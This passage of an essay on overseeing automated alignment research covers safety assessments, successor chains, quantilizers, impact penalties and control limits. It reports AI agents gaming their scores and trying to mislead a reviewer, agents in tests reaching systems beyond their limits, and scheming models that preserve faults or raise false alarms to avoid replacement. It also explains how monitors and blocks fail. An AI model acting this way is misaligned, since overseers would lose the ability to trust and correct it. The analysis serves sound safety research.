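Carlsmith focuses on an earlier milestone, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is AI labour that safely does every thinking task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could still evaluate its work and step in when they found a problem, so reaching the milestone does not require full deference. He argues that an alignment MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. If people could eventually build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP, and they would probably get to the superintelligence sooner with its help.

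Carlsmith would reach the milestone by automating research in stages, starting with the kinds people can evaluate best. Some alignment research tries to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model cheats on its tasks. Other work resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics constrain what researchers can believe. Examples include the tests of MONA by Farquhar and colleagues and the experiments with weak supervisors by Burns and colleagues. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds of research. He worries more about conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or planning an overall strategy.

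Automated researchers could then run many experiments on how to supervise conceptual work. For example, they could leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can recover those results with the AI's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments to see which methods help people find them. Carlsmith suggests building a simulated civilisation, asking an AI to forecast its future and running the simulation to score the forecast. A scheming model could mislead the people who run these experiments, as it could with other tests of transfer.

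Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can automate conceptual alignment research without first doing a great deal of it themselves, just as they could build an AI that does physics without doing a great deal of new physics. He expects, with the same caution, that experiments will be most of what is needed to reach the milestone. This is his reply to the objection that the plan is circular because it seems to need conceptual research in order to automate conceptual research.

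He admits that one conceptual task remains, which is to combine all the experimental results into an accurate estimate of how dangerous the automated researcher is. Mistakes in that estimate could do much more harm than mistakes in capabilities research, where a failed training run wastes money and the company can try again.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and the safety assessment

Bowkis and colleagues focus on this task in their May 2026 paper. Their sketch of automated research draws on plans by Carlsmith, Joshua Clymer and Jan Leike, and they too set scheming aside. They object that honest effort could still produce a convincing but badly wrong conclusion.

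They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus even if they can't define what a bus looks like. Fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise when human judgement about them is systematically wrong.

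Work that looks easy to check often depends on judgements that are hard to verify. An agent that searches a new model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situations and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript. Its code may run without errors even when its experiment provides very little evidence about the model.

The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that a given model is not scheming. The assessment could be a formal argument, a report or one person's judgement. A company needs the estimated risk of scheming to be both low and calibrated. If calibrated assessments gave many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of those models would be scheming. By the rule of three, supporting a rate below 1% would take about 300 such models without a single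 schemer, and no company will have that many.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't learn from its mistakes as safely as other sciences have, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Physicists in the nineteenth century, for example, widely accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905, and the decades of error caused no disaster.

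This premise is the strongest part of their argument. Carlsmith largely agrees with it but disagrees with them about whether people can handle the remaining fuzzy tasks well enough to get started.

### Errors where reviewers do not look

Greenblatt replies to such objections that human researchers would face the same difficult questions and also make mistakes, so the difficulty counts against AI systems only if they would do worse than humans. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that AI systems' mistakes would be harder to find than human ones.

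Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's reports contain ten obvious errors, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Training then reduces each kind in proportion to how often reviewers catch it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 10 | 1 |
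| Subtle errors | 10 | 9 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 10 | 1.8 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 10 | 8.2 |

The reviewers see 82% fewer errors and may conclude that the agent has become very reliable, but the number of errors they miss has fallen by only 18%. They used to catch half of all errors and now catch fewer than a fifth. The agent has improved in this example, but much less than it seems to have. If training also taught the agent to replace obvious errors with subtle ones, it could become worse while appearing to get better.

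AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test can learn from the name what the researchers are looking for, but a reviewer who has only worked with people might not think to check it. Agents also produce far more work than people, so reviewers have less time for each piece. Some of the agents' arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow.

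These are reasons to expect a problem, but nobody has compared how many errors survive review in human and automated alignment research. Human researchers also write for the approval of their peers. The reasons are still enough to reject a simple version of Greenblatt's reply, because a company cannot assume that an AI with an expert's ability makes the same kinds of mistakes as an expert.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

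Even if each research paper is sound, an overseer can misjudge their combined evidence. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten is undermined.

An example with illustrative numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the overseer starts with a 20% probability that the model is scheming and is 90% confident in the theory the papers share. Each paper reports a test that an honest model would certainly pass. If the theory is right, a scheming model would have a 50% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. If the theory is wrong, the tests cannot detect scheming, so a scheming model would pass them all.

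A scheming model would then pass any single test with probability

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55.

If the overseer treats the papers as independent, she will think that a scheming model had only a 0.55^10 ≈ 0.25% chance of passing all ten. The real chance is

0.9 × 0.5^10 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 10.1%.

Bayes' rule turns these into probabilities that the model is scheming after it has passed every test.

| Number of papers | Estimate if she treats them as independent | Correct estimate |
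|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 100 | practically 0% | 2.4% |

With ten papers she underestimates the risk by a factor of about 40, although no paper contains a mistake. Another 90 papers would hardly change the correct estimate, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the theory is wrong. The same problem arises when several AI judges share a blind spot. One study that tested the theory and raised her confidence in it from 90% to 98% would reduce the risk to about 0.5%, which no number of papers like the first ten could do.

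In this example the overseer knows what the papers have in common. Real connections are harder to find, and comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and makes three claims: the first coin landed heads, the second landed heads, and the two coins match. Any two of the claims are independent, but if two are true, the third must be true.

Connections can also change without warning. A new model might learn to influence its own training, which would make every paper that had ruled this out unreliable at the same time.

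The overseer could ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but then she would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture its findings. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much information they had kept. People could then read the new studies properly and examine the evidence more easily, but any false assumptions in the original research could carry over.

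### What automated researchers have achieved

Some of this research is already automated. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one in a training run of about half an hour on a single chip.

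A separate program scored each trained model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. For each benchmark it calculated

(score − starting score) / (perfect score − starting score),

and then took the geometric mean of the results. This rewards methods that help on every benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 5% on another, the ordinary average is 42.5%, but the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.05) = 20%. The evaluators also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

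The agents' leading method beat the untrained model on all ten faults, as measured by a further benchmark the agents had never seen. The chosen methods also reduced the bad behaviour in most of the longer simulated conversations and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten faults. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

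This comparison is biased in the agents' favour. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' method was the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that differed only by random error, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct contest. The result shows that agents can search through many more ideas than people can, at about $4 an hour, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

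The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of their 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, and it may have missed kinds of cheating that it did not recognise.

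One further experiment comes close to asking a model to make its successor safe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one scored 65% on an automated test of all ten faults. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had chosen its solutions by their scores on the same kind of test. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve a stronger model's measured behaviour, but leaves open how well the measurements reflect what the stronger model would do in real use.

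Agents did much worse when they had no numerical score to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test in which agents received the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question.

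Two papers are too few to establish how often agents fail, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Still, the two studies suggest that agents can already do part of what Carlsmith's plan requires. They can improve a number that people have chosen, and they can build and run experiments. The plan also needs them to do ordinary science well, which includes choosing what to measure and working out what the results mean. Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults and the benchmarks themselves, and they warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Judging whether a new model is safe to deploy is research of that kind.

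### A chain of successors

If each model assesses the next, the first model's trustworthiness has to survive many handovers. Suppose each handover is sound with probability 0.95, provided that all the earlier ones were. The chance that ten in a row are sound is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

For a 95% chance that all ten handovers are sound, the company would need each one to have about a 99.5% chance of being sound. That probability is also unlikely to stay the same along the chain. Later models may be better at safety research, but they will have to assess more capable successors, using arguments that people find harder to follow.

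Greenblatt's basin offers a reply, because the calculation assumes that nobody ever repairs a fault. Suppose instead that an unsound model has a probability r of producing a sound successor, perhaps because it notices its own weaknesses and corrects them in the next model. If s is the chance that the current model is sound, the chance that the next one is sound becomes

0.95 × s + r × (1 − s).

Starting from a sound model, ten handovers give these results.

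| Chance that an unsound model has a sound successor (r) | Chance that the tenth successor is sound |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 73% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% |

Repair greatly affects where the chain ends up, but it doesn't change the 40% chance that at least one model along the way is unsound. The reply therefore works only for faults that a later model corrects before they cause a catastrophe.

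The faulty model must also notice its fault and try to keep it out of its successor. A model that is too confident in its forecasts might discover this by checking old ones, and then train its successor to be more careful. A model with a blind spot may pass it on, because it uses the same judgement to examine its successor. A scheming model might recognise the fault and deliberately preserve it. If each handover has a 1% chance of producing a scheming model, and scheming models only approve others like themselves, there is almost a 10% chance that the tenth successor is scheming, even if every other fault is repaired.

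Repair also takes time, because a model has to study its successor's faults before the successor takes over. This work is part of the tax that Greenblatt describes. He notes that the systems may be unable to determine how much of it is enough, because it is hard to measure how trustworthy they are. A company in a close race may therefore hand over to the next model before the current one has found its successor's faults.

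Bowkis and colleagues add a requirement for new models that will also do safety research. Besides showing that such a model is not scheming, the company must estimate whether people and machines will be able to assess its research well enough to judge the next model. If nobody can assess its research, an honest model could be safe to deploy and still be the last in the chain that anyone has good reason to trust.

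## Limiting the damage a wrong output can do

An overseer who cannot tell whether an output is right can ask how much harm it would do if it were wrong. The expected harm from relying on it is

P(wrong) × harm if wrong.

Track records, supervised steps and AI judges all concern how likely an output is to be wrong. The overseer can often reduce the damage a wrong output would do without knowing much about that likelihood. Suppose a company lets an AI agent refund customers up to $50 at a time. The company's payment system blocks any refunds beyond the first 100 each day, and an accountant reviews the refunds every week. The agent can waste at most $50 × 100 × 7 = $35,000 between reviews, even if every refund is a mistake. An engineer can test the daily limit by trying to exceed it, without having to understand the agent's decisions.

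The block is a control measure because it is meant to work whether or not the agent's decisions are right. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" for measures that work before or during a system's operation, and "oversight" mainly for review and repair afterwards. They point out that oversight can prevent harm only through some form of control, since a supervisor who notices an alarm also needs a way to stop the machine.

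Control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge each action as it happens. Engineers can set limits for a fuel injection pump because they know the conditions it will operate in. Manheim and Homewood think setting such limits becomes impossible when a system's context changes or nothing constrains what it may do. An overseer therefore usually has to narrow an AI's job before she can limit the damage it does.

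### When no single decision matters much

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If it starts to behave badly, they can correct it before much harm accumulates.

A simple estimate of the loss is

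errors per day × harm per error × days until correction.

Suppose an AI handles 10,000 insurance claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs the insurer $20. If the insurer takes a week to find and fix the fault, it loses 100 × $20 × 7 = $14,000. Finding and fixing the fault in half the time would save as much as halving the error rate, and may be easier.

Christiano's formal version uses ρ for the most that a single output can matter, k for the delay before the system can learn from a decision, and T for the number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

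ρ × k × √T.

With 100 times as many decisions, this loss grows only tenfold, so the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage the system could do before retraining, is small relative to everything at stake. Such bounds have been proved for simpler kinds of learning. Christiano expects a similar bound for neural networks but does not claim to have proved it.

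The loss has no upper bound if nobody ever notices the error. Suppose the insurer fixes the causes of 90 of its 100 daily errors after a week but never notices the other ten. The 90 daily errors cost $12,600 in total before they are fixed. The other ten cost $200 every day, which adds up to the same amount after nine weeks and to $730,000 after ten years. The estimate also assumes that errors don't multiply. If one false record causes other systems to produce more, and the number doubles every day, there are 128 after a week and more than 16,000 after two.

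An output that people can check soon after acting on it can fit the low-stakes setting, but if nobody can ever check an output, people have no later point at which to correct it. Retraining also requires some measure of which decisions were good. Christiano accepts that nobody can compute this measure exactly, because the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. He studies the low-stakes case because it separates finding a good training objective from preventing sudden catastrophes.

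AI could be dangerous even if every decision were low-stakes. Christiano imagines safeguards so strong that any large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand what AI systems are doing, their situation could still get worse step by step. For example, if people's control over their institutions shrank by 0.1% a day, they would have about 37% of it left after 1,000 days, even though no single day's change would have seemed worth stopping.

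### Choosing at random from trusted options

Searching too hard for the option with the best score can cause harm. Suppose a company's engineers draw up 1,000 plans and an AI scores them. One plan scores highest because it omits precautions that make the others slower. A system that always picks the highest score will choose that plan, even though it would cause a disaster that the scoring rule does not count.

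Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an alternative called a quantilizer. It takes actions from a trusted source, such as the things a person might do, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the best fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the main result: a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has an expected cost at most ten times that of the source, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most a hundred times the source's cost. In general,

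expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the source.

This follows because discarding the lower-ranked actions makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before. The disastrous plan reaches the bound exactly:

| How the company picks one of the 1,000 plans | Chance of the disaster | Average rank of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all of them | 0.1% | about 500th |
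| At random from the top 10% | 1% | about 50th |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | about 5th |
| Highest score | 100% | 1st |

The bound holds however badly the score measures what people want, so an overseer who cannot judge the score can still use the bound. It assumes that any effects missing from the score are harms. *When to use quantilization* covers other cases. If the hidden harm has a known cap, the company may do better by taking the best-scoring action. If actions can have huge hidden benefits as well as huge hidden harms, a quantilizer might stop choosing the beneficial ones, and the only way to get any guarantee is to copy the source exactly.

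Repeated decisions weaken the bound. A company that chose from the top 10% of such a set of plans 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 10% if it chose from all of them at random. The result can be far worse when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Suppose a careful trader sells heavily on one day in ten, independently of what she did the day before. One day of heavy selling is harmless, but ten in a row would crash the market. The probability that she sells heavily on ten given days in a row is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If heavy selling always scores highest, an AI that picks from the top 10% of her possible actions each day will sell heavily every day and crash the market.

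The AI could instead choose among complete ten-day plans, which would bring the chance of a crash back to at most ten times hers, but somebody must then supply a trustworthy source of whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions by assuming that the harms at different steps are independent. The crash violates that assumption, because the tenth day of selling is harmful only after the other nine.

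The bound also protects less when the source of the plans is unsafe. If a saboteur wrote 1% of the plans and made them score highest, a company that chose at random from the top 10% would pick one of them 10% of the time. If he wrote 10%, it would pick one every time. A model that might be scheming is therefore a poor source. People may be a safer source, but if nobody at a company can write an adequate analysis of its next model, the top 10% of human analyses will not contain one.

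### Penalising side effects

A robot rewarded for carrying a box across a room may knock over a vase because its designers forgot to mention vases. They could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they cannot list everything the robot should leave alone. Impact penalties are meant to solve this by discouraging large effects in general.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed penalising an agent for making states of its environment harder to reach. Their measure, relative reachability, compares the state after an action with a baseline and averages the loss of reachability over all possible states. Breaking a vase, for example, is penalised because it makes every state with that vase intact unreachable. The designers set the strength of the penalty so that the agent will still break eggs when the reward is large enough,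 such as the reward for making an omelette.

The agent's behaviour depends heavily on the choice of baseline. In one small grid world, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, since that would be an irreversible change. In another, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, it rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it falls and breaks. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoided both mistakes.

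The measure of change matters too. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, penalised pushing a box aside as heavily as jamming it in a corner, since the agent could not exactly undo either. Relative reachability penalised the second more because a box in the corner makes more states unreachable. With the step-by-step baseline, it gave near-optimal behaviour in all three tests.

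Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces possible states with possible goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the fact that designers can correct a badly specified goal only if the agent has not already destroyed what the right goal requires. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has yet written it down. AUP therefore gives the agent

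task reward − (λ/N) × Σ |Q_i(action) − Q_i(doing nothing)|.

Here Q_i measures how well the agent could achieve the i-th of N other goals after the action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the absolute value bars, the penalty is the same for gaining ability as for losing it. Otherwise an agent could avoid shutdown without penalty, because staying on increases its ability to achieve almost any goal. In the grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent some side effects. But the simplest version of the agent failed a shutdown test, because it compared the effects of its actions only one step ahead.

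Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried AUP in SafeLife, a much larger game with billions of possible states. An agent earns rewards for building or removing patterns of cells, and its side effects are the changes it makes to green cells that have nothing to do with the task. With a penalty based on a single randomly generated goal, they got these results compared with an ordinary agent:

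| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about the same |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, though by very different amounts. It shapes only the behaviour an agent eventually learns, so the agent can still do damage during training. When the researchers set λ too high, the agent stopped moving.

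### Adjusting the penalty after mistakes

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, set λ, the weight on the penalty, automatically. Several weaker AI models score a safe default action and each action the main model might take. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's. The method raises λ after a bad outcome and lowers it slightly after a good one. The user chooses a target rate of bad outcomes, and the actual rate can exceed it by at most an amount inversely proportional to the number of decisions, even if an adversary chooses the situations.

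One test of this used a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a set of games with human labels for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. Without a limit, the rate of avoidable violations was 21.5% and the average reward was 54.0. With a target of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5, only a little better than the 35.0 from always choosing the safest option.

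This is close to the low-stakes setting and has the same weakness. Overman and Bayati prove that their bound holds when there is a delay in finding out whether an action was bad, but only if the delay has a known maximum. They also say that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. It tightens the limit after a loss, which is too late if the first loss is a disaster. The method also needs a safe default action, and doing nothing is not always safe, for example when driving on a winding road. Krakovna and colleagues use that example to show how a baseline can mislead. If the car would crash when the agent does nothing, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

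### Permissions, trials and revocation

Companies can apply the same ideas without a formal penalty by restricting a system's permissions, which limits the harm from each error. For example, hospital infusion pumps have permitted dose ranges, and pilots may use aircraft guidance systems only within specified altitudes, speeds and weather conditions.

Requiring a person to approve every action is often a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Manheim and Homewood warn that some organisations put a person in an automated process as a formality, without giving her the means to exercise judgement. Some systems also act too fast for anyone to intervene. Even the developers of complex software often don't understand the effects of a change, so watching an AI make changes in real time gives them little protection.

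Mistakes are easier to correct when an AI's actions can be reversed. A company might let an agent edit a database only if it keeps a month of daily backups. If somebody notices an error within the month, the company can restore the version from the day before the error. But it cannot recall a secret that the agent has sent to a stranger. Even a database change becomes harder to undo as other people and systems start to rely on it.

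A small trial limits the number of errors that occur before anyone can respond. Suppose a new model has a fault that causes a failure once in 1,000 tasks, and the company needs a week to diagnose and fix it after the first failure. If the company uses the model for all 100,000 of its daily tasks, about 700 failures will occur in that week. If it starts with 1,000 tasks a day, about seven will. But at that rate, a fault that causes a failure once in a million tasks would take nearly three years to appear on average, so the company would probably end the trial without seeing it.

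A successful trial also supports only the use the company tried. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutions should approve an AI for particular uses rather than in general, because its abilities can differ sharply between similar tasks. The paper cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex problem correctly. A hospital might therefore allow a model to draft letters but not to make diagnoses.

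They propose six requirements for a high-stakes use:

- a defined domain
- some way to check the outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- conditions for withdrawing approval

A use that lacks any one of these six should not go ahead, however well it does on the other five. Konrad and colleagues accept institutional review instead of proof as a check on credit or hiring decisions, so some uncheckable outputs could qualify. But a review panel that cannot follow a safety report would formally satisfy the rule without being able to check the report.

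Withdrawing approval shortens the time until an error is corrected, provided someone has decided in advance what will trigger the withdrawal. Konrad and colleagues want a documented threshold, a named decision-maker and a record of how long it takes to act. They also cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which only 9.0% of the documents included a forward-looking study of performance after release. Without such monitoring, a company with a sound withdrawal procedure may never learn that it should use it.

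### When a limit fails

In 2026, AI agents being tested at several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, reached systems that were supposed to be beyond the tests' limits, some of which belonged to other organisations. Developers run such tests partly to find dangerous behaviour before it can hurt anyone, so an overseer cannot assume that a test is harmless just because it is a test. She also needs evidence that its limits hold.

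Suppose the block on refunds has a 0.1% chance of failing, and that the agent could then lose $100 million before anyone noticed. This adds $100,000 to the expected loss, nearly three times the most the company could lose in a week with the block working. An overseer who assumed the block could not fail would leave out most of the expected loss.

A second block helps less if both can fail for the same reason, just as extra AI judges help less when they share a blind spot. If the second block had the same failure rate as the first and failed independently, it would cut the added expected harm to $100. If a tenth of each block's failures came from a shared cause, such as one engineer setting up both incorrectly, the added expected harm would be at least $10,000. Companies can reduce this risk by having separate teams build the blocks and by deliberately testing them, but a block's success against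 one model is weaker evidence that it will work against a more capable successor.

This is still better than judging an uncheckable output. People can inspect permissions, try to get past a block and practise shutting a system down. They can also learn from small failures, if these are visible and the company looks for them.

### Advice that acts through people

Limits on an AI's own actions do little to reduce the damage from a wrong strategy, design or safety judgement, because that damage happens when people act on the output. A company could run its current model on a sealed computer and let it do nothing but write a report. If the model wrongly reports that the next model is safe, the company may deploy a dangerous model even though every limit on the current one held.

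An impact penalty has the same difficulty. Until somebody reads the report, the world is almost the same as if the AI had done nothing. Measuring the report's impact would require predicting what its readers will do and what will happen as a result, which is much of what the overseer could not work out.

An overseer who cannot check an AI's advice can instead limit how far people act on it. For example, engineers can build a prototype of an AI's design and test it under heavy loads, which works for faults that appear quickly. But if a fault in a new type of bridge takes twenty years to show, and builders put up 50 such bridges a year, there will be 1,000 of them by the time anyone sees it. Some strategies allow no useful trial. A government that gives up a small part of a disputed territory may learn little about giving up the rest, because its neighbour may respond quite differently to the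 larger concession.

The company can guard against a wrong report on the next model by limiting the model itself. It might start with a two-week trial in which only 100 employees use the model and it has no access to outside systems. If these limits hold, they cap the harm during the trial, which may also reveal common faults. But a scheming model would have reason to behave well until the company relaxed the limits, so the company would have to rely on the report again each time it decided to relax them. It might also need the report to decide which limits were strong enough to begin with.

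## Declining to act on advice that cannot be checked

An overseer can decline to act on an output when no limit would make an error in it tolerable. Whether she should do so depends on how likely the output is to be right and what she would lose by not using it.

Suppose right advice gains her G, wrong advice loses her L, and declining is worth zero. If the advice is right with probability p, acting on it is worth on average

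pG − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only when

p > L/(L + G).

If acting on wrong advice would do as much harm as acting on right advice would do good, the threshold is one half, so an overseer should act on any advice that is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong report on a new model would do 999 times as much harm as a right one would do good, the threshold is 0.999, and an overseer who is 99% sure of the report should decline to act on it. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 similar reports without a mistake.

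In terms of odds, the same rule is to act only when p/(1 − p) exceeds L/G. In the earlier example of a model that had passed 100 proxy tasks, the chance of a misleading safety report was still 5.3%. The odds that the report is sound are therefore about 18 to 1, so the company should act on it only if the loss from being wrong is less than about 18 times the gain from being right. Control measures lower the threshold for p by reducing L. For example, a restricted trial that caps the loss at 9G lowers it from 0.999 to 0.9.

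### When declining has a cost

Declining is rarely free. A patient who refuses a drug stays ill, and a company that delays a product loses sales. If declining costs C, the overseer should act when

p > (L − C)/(L + G).

When L equals G, a cost half as large as the gain cuts the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. When L is 999G, the same cost hardly matters:

| Cost of declining | Threshold when L = 999G |
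|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 |
| G | 0.998 |
| 10G | 0.989 |
| 99G | 0.900 |
| 499G | 0.500 |

If an error in a report would be catastrophic, losing a year's profit by waiting gives a company almost no more reason to act on it. The company can act with much less confidence in the report only if declining risks something nearly as bad as the catastrophe.

Declining to follow advice can also be dangerous. A government that rejects an AI's advice to give up territory is choosing to keep it, which may bring the war the AI warned of. The government has to compare the advice with what it would do otherwise, and it may be just as unsure about the alternative.

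The threshold for acting on a warning is much lower than for acting on a reassurance. If the current model reports that its successor is dangerous, believing it loses the company some time if the warning is false but avoids a catastrophe if it is true. With the same numbers as before, the threshold for heeding the warning is 0.001. An overseer can therefore reasonably act on an uncheckable warning and reject an uncheckable reassurance from the same model. However, a scheming model could raise false alarms to avoid being replaced.

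### Declining part of the advice

An overseer can often use the parts of an output that she can check. An AI's safety report might identify a bug in the company's monitoring software and also conclude that the new model is safe. Engineers can confirm and fix the bug without accepting the conclusion, just as a mathematician can choose to use only those of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts that come with a Lean proof. But finding that the bug is real should not make the overseer more confident in the conclusion, because a report written to mislead her could include real bugs too.

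She can also ask for a weaker answer that people can check, such as a situation in which the new model does serious harm. If the current model finds none, she has learned little unless she has separate reason to think it would have found and reported one.

Waiting for evidence can be better than either acting now or refusing. Suppose following right advice gains 100, following wrong advice loses 900, and the advice is 95% likely to be right. Acting beats refusing when that probability is above 90%, so acting now is worthwhile, with an average gain of 50. But if a six-month delay loses 10 and reveals whether the advice is right, waiting gains an average of 0.95 × 100 − 10 = 85. If the advice were only 80% likely to be right, acting now would lose 100 on average and refusing would gain nothing, while waiting would still gain 70. Waiting has no benefit if the evidence will never arrive, as when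 a government cannot learn what would have happened had it chosen differently.

Finally, the overseer can treat the output as a list of suggestions. The government could ask an AI for ten ways to settle the border dispute and have its own diplomats choose one for reasons they understand. A bad proposal then does harm only if the diplomats also misjudge it. But they will reject good proposals they don't understand, as MONA's overseers might have rejected move 37. The AI also still selects the ten proposals they see.

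### Dividing decisions between people and a calibrated AI

An organisation with thousands of similar decisions to make can let an AI make some and leave the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out how to divide them. In its online experiment, participants judged whether statements were true or false, and GPT-4o gave a probability x that each statement was true.

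If the AI decides alone based on its estimate x, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The economists compared this with V(x), the chance that a person who sees the estimate answers correctly. In an invented example, people are right 88% of the time when they see an estimate of 95%, and 70% of the time when they see one of 55%. The AI alone would be right 95% of the time in the first kind of case and 55% in the second, so the organisation should automate the first and give the second to people.

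In the experiment, the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's estimate, though showing them the estimate added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues predicted the accuracy of five policies from the first round of data, then tested them on participants, and each prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. In an August 2026 revision, they estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy would give people a much smaller but still substantial share of the cases, and it would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

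The method assumes that the AI is calibrated, meaning that 95% of the statements it gives a 95% probability are true. Fact-checkers can test this because they have databases of statements that people have labelled true or false. Nobody has such a database of safety reports on highly capable models. Without one, a company cannot measure the AI's calibration or how often its own reviewers are right.

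Good calibration on checkable questions might not carry over to uncheckable ones, for the same reasons that success on proxy tasks might not. The fact-checking experiment also required somebody to answer every question, but an overseer with a hard safety question should be able to conclude that neither the AI nor her staff can answer it well enough.

### Oracles that do not gain by steering their readers

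Advice can influence the person deciding whether to follow it. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. The design assumes that its confinement holds, so that it can affect the world only through its answers. Armstrong warned in *Risks and mitigation strategies* that people would still be vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or might simply come to depend on the oracle, but he considered oracles strictly safer than AIs that can act freely. The essay *Dreams of Friendliness* also warns that an oracle might answer a question without considering the consequences of its answer, and so give no warning of them.

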